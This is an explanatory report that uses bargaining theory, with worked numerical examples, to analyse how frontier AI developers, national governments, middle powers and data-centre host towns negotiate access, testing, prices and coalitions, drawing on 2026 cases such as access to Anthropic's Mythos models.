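# Bargaining and self-binding commitments between frontier AI developers, states and smaller actors

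## The parties, the stakes and what makes a promise credible

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They bargain with governments, regulators and towns for things they cannot provide themselves, such as land and electricity for data centres, permission to sell their models, and large public-sector customers. In return, governments, regulators and towns want access to the models, early warning of dangers, limits on use, money, and some influence over how fast the technology moves.

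Much of what frontier AI developers, states and smaller actors agree on consists of memoranda of understanding, voluntary commitments and public pledges, which courts mostly would not enforce. Anyone who receives such a promise has to judge for themselves whether the other side will keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to do this, and the basic reasoning needs only arithmetic.

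### Who bargains, and over what

An American lab bargains mainly with the federal government, and much of that bargaining in 2026 concerned testing before release. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the US Commerce Department housed in its standards institute, NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before the public can use them. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could examine the dangerous capabilities properly.

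In June President Trump signed an executive order that asks, but does not require, labs to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. The White House has kept its framework for the reviews confidential, and neither the government nor a lab has to publish the results or disclose that the lab took part, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration also collects pledges, including the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. Duball treats that commitment as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

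The US government also buys from the labs, and as a customer it bargains with them over limits on use. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to a 40% discount for government agencies while it was still in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

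Labs also deal with foreign states, usually smaller ones. In April, the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covers technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic also undertakes to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The memorandum ends with a statement that it is "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither party to future arrangements. Singapore has a memorandum with OpenAI, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information says involves more than S$300 million from OpenAI. Singapore signed another with Anthropic in October 2026, covering testing and evaluation. An Anthropic official told The Business Times that this memorandum does not give Singapore priority access to new models before their commercial release (*Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on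 soil’ in Singapore*).

Some counterparts have far less money than the developers. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British equivalent's budget. Anthropic, whose models CAISSI might examine, was meanwhile preparing a stock-market listing that could value the company at more than $2 trillion.

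Towns and counties that host data centres are smaller still. Some of them now sign community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises a locality money, services or restrictions on the project. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the first major ones for data centres in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) reviews ten such agreements and draws on interviews with local officials, several of whom could not name a data centre that had closed. The provisions on what a company owes when it shuts a site down are therefore untested so far.

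The pace of development is probably the hardest subject to bargain over, since a lab that slows down gives up revenue and possibly its lead. A September 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes a way to make slowing down easier to accept, the *if-then commitment*, in which a developer agrees that if a model has some dangerous capability, it will delay deployment or further development until certain protections are in place. A developer that doubts the danger gives up little by signing, because it does not expect the capability to appear for a long time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of roughly this kind by 2024. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies made a broader request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

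### The stronger side changes

Labs valued in the trillions can still be the weaker party when they deal with a state. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody until the government lifted the controls. The company disputed the government's reasons in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, but complied anyway.

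The US government can also influence the labs' dealings with other states. Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, and that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Although Britain had a working relationship with the labs throughout, its access still depended on the US government, which was not a party to that relationship.

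A small state can depend on a lab much as the lab depends on Washington. Singapore uses Anthropic's model Claude nearly six times as much as its population alone would predict, and more than 1,500 engineers and technical staff at its government technology agency have adopted the company's coding tool. If Anthropic withdrew, the loss would presumably be far greater for Singapore than for Anthropic.

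Larger states without frontier labs (*middle powers*) fall in between. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the American technology industry needs lithography machines, memory chips and semiconductor materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

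Host communities have more bargaining power than their size suggests because they can refuse permits. Local opposition has become a bottleneck for building data centres even though President Trump backs them. Meta and Amazon have each said that they will spend $1 billion on incentives for host communities, and a data-centre executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026) said, "It's impossible to build without them." A county board with no influence over a model's safeguards may still be able to block the data centre meant to run it.

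Wealth is a poor guide to any of these cases. A better guide is how well each party could manage without the other and how much it could harm the other, both of which game theorists quantify.

### Games, payoffs and a running example

A *game* is a complete description of who chooses, what they can choose and in what order, and the *payoff* each party gets under every combination of choices. A payoff is a single number that has to cover everything the party cares about, such as revenue, security, prestige and votes. Putting all of these on one scale is crude, but it forces the analyst to state what each side stands to lose.

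Take a lab and a small state. The state would put the lab's models into its hospitals, schools and ministries; the lab would get revenue, a data-centre site and a government customer to show to others. The deal is worth 100 to the two of them together. Without it the lab has 40, from using the same staff and computing power elsewhere, and the state has 10, from getting by on older or free models. (These are invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

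The pair (40, 10) is the *disagreement point*: what each party gets while, or if, there is no deal. The *surplus* is what the deal adds to that:

100 − (40 + 10) = 50

Any division that gives the lab more than 40 and the state more than 10 leaves both better off than no deal. These divisions range from 89 for the lab and 11 for the state to 41 for the lab and 59 for the state, and nothing so far favours one over another.

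An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving the talks for good and dealing elsewhere. It can differ from the disagreement point, though people often confuse the two. The state's disagreement payoff is 10, which it gets while the talks continue. If a rival lab has offered it terms worth 25, it can accept them only by ending the talks. Unless stated otherwise, neither side in the example has an outside option better than its disagreement payoff.

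A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a gain in the next period is worth today. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now, and a payoff of 10 in two years is worth 8.1. A payoff of 10 every year forever, starting today, is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 to a party with a discount factor of 0.9, but 20 to a party with 0.5. A government that expects to lose the next election, or a lab that is short of cash, may act as though its discount factor were low.

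An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

### A promise in two steps

Suppose the lab and the state have settled on 65 for the lab and 35 for the state. The deal requires the state to move first by rebuilding its systems around the lab's model and retraining its staff. The state does so because the lab has promised continued access at the agreed price. Once the state has invested, the lab decides whether to keep that promise.

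By then the state cannot easily go back. The lab can raise the price, or threaten to withdraw access, until it has nearly everything the deal was worth. If the lab ends up with 95 and the state with 0, with 5 lost in the disruption, the state is worse off than if it had never signed, because it has used up what it had in making the move.

| What happens | Lab | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state declines to invest | 40 | 10 |
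| The state invests and the lab keeps its promise | 65 | 35 |
| The state invests and the lab breaks its promise | 95 | 0 |

Game theorists solve this by *backward reasoning*, starting with the last decision and working towards the first. At the last step, the lab gets 65 if it keeps its promise and 95 if it breaks it, so it breaks it. Breaking an agreement for a short-term gain is called *defection*. The state can predict this, so at the first step it is choosing between 0 if it invests and 10 if it doesn't, and it declines. This outcome is an equilibrium because the state would lose by investing, given what the lab would do, and the lab cannot gain while the state stays out.

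Each side ends up with 25 less than if the promise had been kept. In a *commitment problem* like this one, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind its future conduct.

A promise or threat is *credible* if the party making it will find it worthwhile to carry out when the time comes. The lab's promise fails this test even if the lab is sincere on the day it signs. Its assurances are *cheap talk*, messages that bind nobody and do not themselves change anyone's payoffs, and a lab that meant to break its word would give the same ones. Dividing the 100 differently would not rescue the deal either. The lab would need at least 95 to resist the temptation, which would leave the state at most 5, and the state already has 10.

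Suppose the lab arranges beforehand to lose 31 if it breaks the promise, for example by placing that sum with a third party who will give it to someone else. Breaking the promise now yields 95 − 31 = 64 and keeping it yields 65, so the lab keeps it. The state foresees this and invests. The lab never pays the penalty, and it has raised its payoff from 40 to 65 by making one of its own choices worse. A *commitment* is a step that removes some of a party's own later choices or makes them worse. A party is *self-binding* when it uses a commitment to limit its own conduct, usually to gain trust or better terms.

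The standard illustration of a credible commitment comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees it happen. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might make binding agreements, includes this requirement in its definition of a commitment mechanism, which has to be credible from the outside. A lab's promise to government testers under a confidential framework may bind the lab firmly, but it would do little to reassure a foreign state that cannot read it.

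Threats have to pass the same test. If the lab says it will walk out unless it gets 85, and the state holds firm at an offer of 50, the lab loses 10 by walking out. Unless something commits the lab to walking out, the state has reason to ignore the threat.

Real states are rarely certain whether access will continue. Let *q* be the probability a state assigns to access continuing on the agreed terms. Investing is then worth 35*q* on average, which beats the 10 from staying out when *q* is above about 29%. A state with a better fallback needs more reassurance. If its disagreement payoff is 20, the threshold rises to 57%.

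The reason access might end makes no difference to this calculation, which is awkward for labs. The June 2026 directive cut off paying customers whom Anthropic wanted to keep. However tightly a lab binds itself, it cannot bind its home government, so a careful foreign buyer has to estimate how both Washington and the lab will behave.

The two-step game is deliberately simple, with parties who meet once, know each other's payoffs and never take offence. Three questions recur in fuller versions of the game and in real bargains: how the parties divide the gains, whether they keep their promises, and whether the weaker side accepts the terms and stays. An offer of 88 for the lab and 12 for the state, for example, leaves the state better off than no deal, but a government that has to defend those terms to its voters might well turn them down.

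## How each side's alternatives decide the split

The lab and the state would both gain from many different divisions of the 100. The mathematician John Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that a few assumptions about how reasonable people bargain are enough to pick out one division. Before then, economists had long thought that the facts of a case like this could not settle which division the parties would reach, and they attributed the result to "bargaining ability".

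### Nash's formula

Nash imagined two bargainers who are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He counted what each gets without cooperation, the disagreement point, as zero, so that only gains over it matter. He then required that the parties never settle on a deal when another would make both better off, and that they gain equally if their positions are identical. He also required that ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice, and that the units used to measure each side's payoff make no difference.

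Only one rule meets all of these conditions. The parties choose the deal for which the two gains, multiplied together, give the largest number. In the running example a 65–35 split gives 25 × 25 = 625, a 70–30 split gives 30 × 20 = 600, and an 80–20 split gives 400. When the parties can pass value between them as easily as money, the product is always largest when the gains are equal, so

payoff = own disagreement payoff + half the surplus

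The lab gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the state gets 10 + 25 = 35. Each gains 25 from the deal, but the lab ends up with more because it started from a better position.

Suppose the state's disagreement payoff rises from 10 to 30, perhaps because it has trained its own engineers. The surplus shrinks to 100 − (40 + 30) = 30, and the split becomes 55 for the lab and 45 for the state. The state could have reached the same split by lowering the lab's disagreement payoff from 40 to 20 while its own stayed at 10. Nash's 1950 paper rules out that tactic by assuming that neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent. In his 1953 paper, each side first binds itself to a threat, and the threats determine the disagreement point. That version better fits a government that can order a lab to switch off a model.

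Nash's payoffs measure satisfaction, which depends partly on a party's attitude to risk. If the 100 is money and the state's satisfaction grows only with the square root of its gain, the state prefers a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. The product is then largest when the lab takes two thirds of the surplus, and the split becomes about 73 to 27. A government that fears losing the deal therefore gets worse terms.

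### The cost of waiting

Nash's formula leaves out the haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a division of the surplus. The other accepts, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later, and this can go on forever. Each side discounts what it gets later, so a given share is worth less to it the longer the haggling lasts. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains the model and its later extensions.

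*ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides (Osborne 2018), starts with a two-round version, which is easier to follow. The lab makes an offer, and if the state refuses, the state makes a final one. In that last round the lab would accept almost nothing, so the state would take the whole surplus. If the state's discount factor is 0.90, getting the whole surplus next period is worth the same to the state as getting 0.90 of it now. The lab therefore has to offer 0.90 straight away and keeps 0.10.

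Without a final round, neither side has this advantage. Each has to offer the other exactly what the other would get by refusing and making its own proposal a period later. Let *x* be the lab's share when the lab proposes, *y* the state's share when the state proposes, and δ1 and δ2 the discount factors of the lab and the state. Then

1 − *x* = δ2 × *y*

1 − *y* = δ1 × *x*

and solving the pair gives the first proposer's share:

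*x* = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

With discount factors of 0.95 for the lab and 0.90 for the state, the lab's share of the surplus is 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.69, if it proposes first. Both sides keep their disagreement payoffs while they talk, so delay reduces only the value of the surplus, and the lab ends up with 40 + 34.5 = 74.5 against 25.5 for the state. If the state proposes first, it gets 27.2, so going first adds less than two points, and patience matters far more. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears, but the lab still gets about 67% of the surplus because it is more patient. Two equally patient parties would then split the surplus equally, as in Nash's formula.

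In Rubinstein's model, bargainers settle at once because each can work out where the talks would lead. Long negotiations must come from something the model omits, such as one side not knowing how badly the other needs a deal. People in laboratory experiments also depart from the model. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which used unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcomes, and that players tended to refuse inequitable offers.

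### When an offer from elsewhere changes nothing

Now suppose the state has an outside option, an offer from a rival lab worth 30. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would actually do better by taking it. On their account, it is a mistake to put 30 into Nash's formula as the state's disagreement payoff, which would give the state 45.

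A threat to leave affects the split only if it is credible. If the parties are equally patient, the state expects 35 from staying and 30 from leaving. The lab knows this, so it ignores the threat and keeps offering 35. If the rival offers 45, the threat becomes credible and the lab has to match it, but has no reason to go higher.

| Rival's offer to the state | Lab and state, if the offer counted as the disagreement payoff | Lab and state, if it is an outside option |
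| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 57.5 and 42.5 | 65 and 35 |
| 30 | 55 and 45 | 65 and 35 |
| 45 | 47.5 and 52.5 | 55 and 45 |
| 65 | no deal | no deal |

A modest outside offer helps an impatient state more than a patient one. With the unequal discount factors above, the impatient state could expect only 25.5 without such an offer, so an offer of 30 raises its payoff to 30.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the two predictions in an experiment, and theirs did well against the conventional one. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, later varied discount factors, outside options, the chance of the talks ending and who moved first, all in one design. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. The bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared, and players without an outside option demanded more than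 the theory predicted. But behaviour tended to differ between conditions in the predicted direction, so the theory seems a better guide to who gains from a change than to the exact split.

The principle also depends on small details of procedure. It holds when a party can walk out only after refusing an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to improve its terms. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone, the other side may or may not believe a "final offer", and the model has several equilibria.

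Which number belongs in the formula depends on how the talks could end:

- **The talks can simply drag on.** The disagreement payoff is what each side gets in the meantime. A town negotiating with a data-centre developer is often in this position, and so is a firm during a strike.
- **An outside event may end the talks for good.** What each side would have afterwards then counts as well, in proportion to how likely the event is compared with how impatient the parties are. Suppose the state has 10 during the talks and would have 30 after a breakdown. If the two forces are equally strong, it bargains as though its disagreement payoff were 20. This suits a foreign government negotiating with an American lab that Washington might stop at any moment.
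- **One side can leave for another supplier.** The other supplier's offer sets a floor under that side's payoff and otherwise does nothing. An exclusive national contract, for which two labs compete, fits this description.

### Who got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by its account could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The listed launch partners were mostly large American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Britain's AI Security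 Institute also tested the model and published an evaluation that month.

The US government also wanted access to Mythos, despite its quarrel with Anthropic. Some agencies were negotiating for access by mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The administration evidently lacked alternatives to Mythos good enough to make its boycott comfortable.

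Other governments had less to offer. Germany's central bank called publicly for European access. India's finance minister convened an emergency meeting on the threat to banks, and a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume the country would always have early access to every frontier model. ORF Middle East, a think tank that collected these reactions, observes that none of these institutions could compel a private American company to provide what their regulators thought their financial systems needed.

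At the end of April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and computing power as the reasons. Officials including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. If they were right, new users would have competed for capacity with existing users, including the National Security Agency.

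The objection did not last. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). The new organisations came from more than 15 countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that account, the countries gained access because Anthropic had its own reasons to protect widely used software wherever it was maintained, not because they bargained well.

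The European Union's dealings with Anthropic come closer to a real negotiation. The EU had been lobbying for access to Mythos, and in May it obtained OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In late May Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had told the European Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. The two sides also had to settle what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, according to the Lithuanian news site diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*.

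The directive of 12 June then led Anthropic to suspend the newer Mythos 5 for everyone. Two weeks later the government let the company restore access, but only for certain US organisations (Euronews's *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026)). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Mythos 5.1 existed by then, but ENISA did not get it (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)).

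### What leverage the excluded states had

The EU could use OpenAI's model without ending its talks with Anthropic, and the model improved its position while those talks continued. This makes the model part of the EU's disagreement payoff rather than an outside option, so Nash's formula predicts better terms for the EU even if it preferred Mythos. Anthropic's offer came in the same month, which fits the prediction, but this is weak evidence because the EU had already been pressing for access and other states gained access without a comparable substitute.

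Delay probably hurt the EU more than Anthropic. A model that finds software flaws is most valuable before attackers have an equally capable one, so each month spent arguing over the type and scope of access made that access less valuable to the EU. Anthropic had other customers, and it could not have delivered during part of the summer even if the two sides had agreed on terms. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the EU's greater losses from delay would give it a lower discount factor and therefore a smaller share.

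The EU's larger difficulty was that it needed agreement from both Anthropic and Washington. Rubinstein's result no longer holds when a third party must also consent. In an example by Avner Shaked, described in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, three players take turns proposing a division that all of them must accept. If the discount factor is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, including one that leaves a player with nothing. The size of the EU's market, or the quality of its fallback, therefore determines much less of the split than it would in a negotiation with Anthropic alone.

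Some of the excluded states have things that Washington or the labs want. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) names two interests that middle powers share with the companies: the companies need these states' trust as customers, and both sides want to avoid widespread failures of computer systems. It expects these interests to count for more if the states negotiate as a bloc. It also considers aligning with one superpower, by offering public data or energy in exchange for access, but warns that this would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Britain tested the first Mythos early but still went without Mythos 5.1 for a time.

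### Open-weight models as an alternative

*Open-weight* models are ones that anyone can download and run on their own computers. An order like the one of 12 June cannot reach a copy that a ministry already holds, so some argue that such models free smaller states from dependence on American labs.

The best open-weight models are close in quality to the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the strongest, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In the spring, CAISI estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap has not necessarily narrowed by five months. DeepSeek charged about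 a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. ORF Middle East argues that open models need only be good enough for most business uses, that the Chinese ones already are, and that customers then choose on price.

For ordinary uses, there is a strong argument that better open models improve a state's bargaining position. The state in the running example had a disagreement payoff of 10 from older or free models. If better open models raise that payoff to 20, Nash's formula gives the state 40 instead of 35, even if it never stops using the lab's model. The gain does not depend on a threat to leave, because the state can run the open model while it negotiates.

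*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a wider gap in cyber capabilities than Raschka's three months. If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos, a state that Anthropic had turned away in April could have downloaded a comparable model in October or November, and so could the criminals it feared. Raschka's figure also leaves out any model that a lab is withholding from the public, and those are the models governments were pleading for.

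Running a large model for a whole country also takes a lot of computing power. The chips are mostly American, so a state with its own copy of a model is still exposed to US export rules, as Japan's Noetra project is. Brookings therefore recommends stocking advanced chips and using open-weight models as a fallback when access to closed ones is restricted, but concedes that no such measure would close the gap in computing power. Downloading a model also does not reveal how its developer trained it, so hidden biases or deliberately planted weaknesses may remain. ORF Middle East also expects American trade and security agencies to scrutinise states that adopt Chinese models widely, much as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. For these reasons, it describes the choice as one between two kinds of dependence.

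The supply of new open models is also uncertain. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, doubts that Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models once other countries rely on them. A state can keep using the copies it already has, but they will become outdated.

So open-weight models help a smaller state get better terms from AI suppliers, and they may be all it needs for routine work. But it still depends on those suppliers for frontier models, the kind at issue in the Mythos dispute.

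### Terms for importing AI

Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, thinks they should import frontier models under agreements between governments and developers instead of trying to build their own or relying on ordinary subscriptions. The agreements would cover the government's own use and set guarantees and conditions for private firms' contracts with the developer.

The safeguards depend on what the importer fears:

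| What the supplier might do | What Leicht recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Raise prices or offer a weaker product | Build systems so that another supplier's model can replace the current one |
| Cut back supply when computing power is short | Buy from providers in several countries, and build some domestic capacity |
| Cut the country off altogether | Run security-critical uses in secure national data centres, and keep a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, within reach |

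The ability to switch gets a state a better price and also makes it more willing to invest. For the state with a disagreement payoff of 20 and a deal worth 40, if a cut-off would leave it with nothing, investing is worthwhile only when the chance of continued access, *q*, is above 50%. If it can return to an open model after a cut-off and still get 15, investing is worthwhile when 40*q* + 15(1 − *q*) is more than 20, so *q* only has to be above 20%. A lab that makes switching easy gives up some power to raise prices later, but it can sell to customers who would otherwise be too wary to buy.

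A state can also gain bargaining power from what it supplies. In an earlier essay, Leicht advises middle powers to specialise in things that AI makes scarcer, such as robotics, industrial data and the machinery for making chips, and to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. If that forecast is right, waiting hurts the importer more than the exporter, so the importer gets a smaller share.

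Building up alternatives can also offend the other side. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option to strengthen its position against a buyer. Their results suggest that buyers who see this investment as opportunistic become less willing to treat the seller well, although standard theory predicts that the seller should invest. A fallback that a state needs anyway, for example to keep hospitals running during a cut-off, is easier to defend to a supplier than one it builds only to get a lower price.

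## When weaker states bargain together

Several states can together build a fallback that none of them could afford alone. Suppose three states each face the lab of the running example, and each would get 35 by negotiating separately. Sending one negotiator for all three does not by itself change what they get. The three deals are worth 300 in total, and the disagreement payoffs add up to 30 for the states and 120 for the lab, which leaves a surplus of 150. The states get their 30 plus half the surplus, for a total of 105, which is again 35 each.

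Now suppose they pool their engineers and computing power to run a shared model, which is worth 75 to them (25 each) while the talks go on. Nash's formula then gives

surplus = 300 − (120 + 75) = 105

states' payoff = 75 + 52.5 = 127.5, or 42.5 each

The lab gets 57.5 from each deal instead of 65. The states gain 22.5 in total, even if they drop the shared model on the day they sign, so the model is worth building if it costs less than that. But it has to work during the talks. If the states could use it only after leaving the talks, it would be worth less than the 35 each already expects from a deal, and the terms would not change.

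Pooling can also weaken the lab's fallback. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and audits. A lab that loses one customer can use its staff and computing power elsewhere, but replacing three at once is harder. If losing all three cut the lab's disagreement payoff from 40 to 30 per state, each state would get 40 even without a shared model. The threat of losing them is weaker when labs are short of computing power and have other customers waiting.

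### Buying off one member

Suppose the shared model runs only if all three states contribute. The lab offers one of them 50 to leave and sign separately, and the state accepts because this is more than the 42.5 it would get by staying. The other two lose the shared model, which leaves them with a fallback of 10 each, and they settle for 35 each. The lab gives the three states 120 in total instead of 127.5, so it gains 7.5. The defector also gains 7.5, and the other two states lose 15 between them.

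Any offer between 42.5 and 57.5 would leave both the lab and the defector better off than the joint deal. The lab may be able to offer less, because a state that expects one of its partners to defect will compare the offer with the 35 it would get after the coalition collapses, and might accept 36. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) described middle powers that negotiate alone with a great power in similar terms in *Davos 2026*, his January speech to the World Economic Forum: "We compete with each other to be the most accommodating."

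In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects Washington to make offers of this kind. In his example, the United States uses data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls to tempt a close ally, such as Britain, out of a joint AI project. He doubts that Britain would refuse, or that it would even join the project in the first place.

### When a coalition holds

The *core* is the set of splits that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. Among the three states alone, the equal split is in the core, because two states bargaining without the third would get 70 between them, less than the 85 they get under the equal split.

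But the lab can be part of a subgroup too. Under the joint deal, the lab and any one state have 172.5 + 42.5 = 215 between them. If they make their own deal and the other two states then settle for 35 each, they have 300 − 70 = 230. To remove this temptation, no two states could get more than 70 together, which limits all three to 105. But as a bloc they can get 127.5. No split satisfies both conditions, so the core is empty. (This counts the deals that the lab goes on to sign with the states left behind. The simplest version of the core ignores them, and would wrongly suggest that the coalition is safe.)

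Side payments don't solve this on their own. The two loyal states could each give up 7.5 to raise the tempted one to 57.5, the most the lab could offer. But that leaves them with 35 each, and the lab can then win over one of them by offering 36. Side payments work better when only one member is open to offers.

Binding membership works if the penalty for leaving is large enough. Suppose each state deposits 16 with a third party and forfeits it by leaving. A state that left and got the lab's maximum of 57.5 would keep only 41.5, so all three stay and nobody loses a deposit. The states could also give one purchasing body the sole authority to sign for them, so that no member could accept the 50 in a separate deal.

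A coalition is also harder to break up if its shared alternative still works after one state leaves. If any two states could keep the model running at 25 each, they would still get 42.5 each after the third left, and paying the third state 50 to leave would raise the lab's total bill to 135. To come out ahead, the lab would have to lure away two of the three states, at 43 each.

### What middle powers have proposed

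In his Davos speech, Carney urged middle powers to combine instead of competing for favour. He was most specific about critical minerals, for which Canada was forming buyers' clubs anchored in the G7. On AI, he mentioned only cooperation with like-minded democracies. By June, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa thought the speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. Carney had also reportedly agreed by then that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

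Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies. A state can specialise in something the AI industry cannot do without, as the Netherlands has with ASML's chip-making machines. It can also align with one superpower, share resources and bargaining with other states, or hedge by combining suppliers from several countries. For states that share, Chatham House recommends buying computing power jointly and harmonising procurement rules. It thinks sharing works best among states that face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline, and that small groups such as the Nordic countries may manage this more easily than the EU.

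Building a frontier model together is a far more ambitious form of sharing. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD.AI website that does not represent the OECD's views, makes the economic case. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while running it costs more with each user. Countries could therefore share the cost of training and each run the model on their own computers. The article cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and will cost several billion within a few years.

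Leicht's estimate is $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
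| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

The two figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Leicht argues that the cost of a final training run is misleading, since a lab uses far more computing power on experiments, later stages of training and running its own coding agents. If he is right, Europe's planned capacity is also too small. The OECD.AI article counts five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, about a sixth of the chips on Leicht's list. Brookings doubts that any coalition could match American spending, which it expects to exceed $700 billion in 2026 for five companies alone. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses.

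Leicht's likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American security guarantees to join reliably. As with the deposit in the example, members would commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a defector could not take back. Any member that left early would also lose its stake in the resulting company.

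The project would also need American chips. If Washington blocked them, the members would hold back the lithography machines and materials that the American chip industry needs, in the hope that Nvidia would lobby on their behalf. Threats like this can lose their force once a state carries them out. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers.

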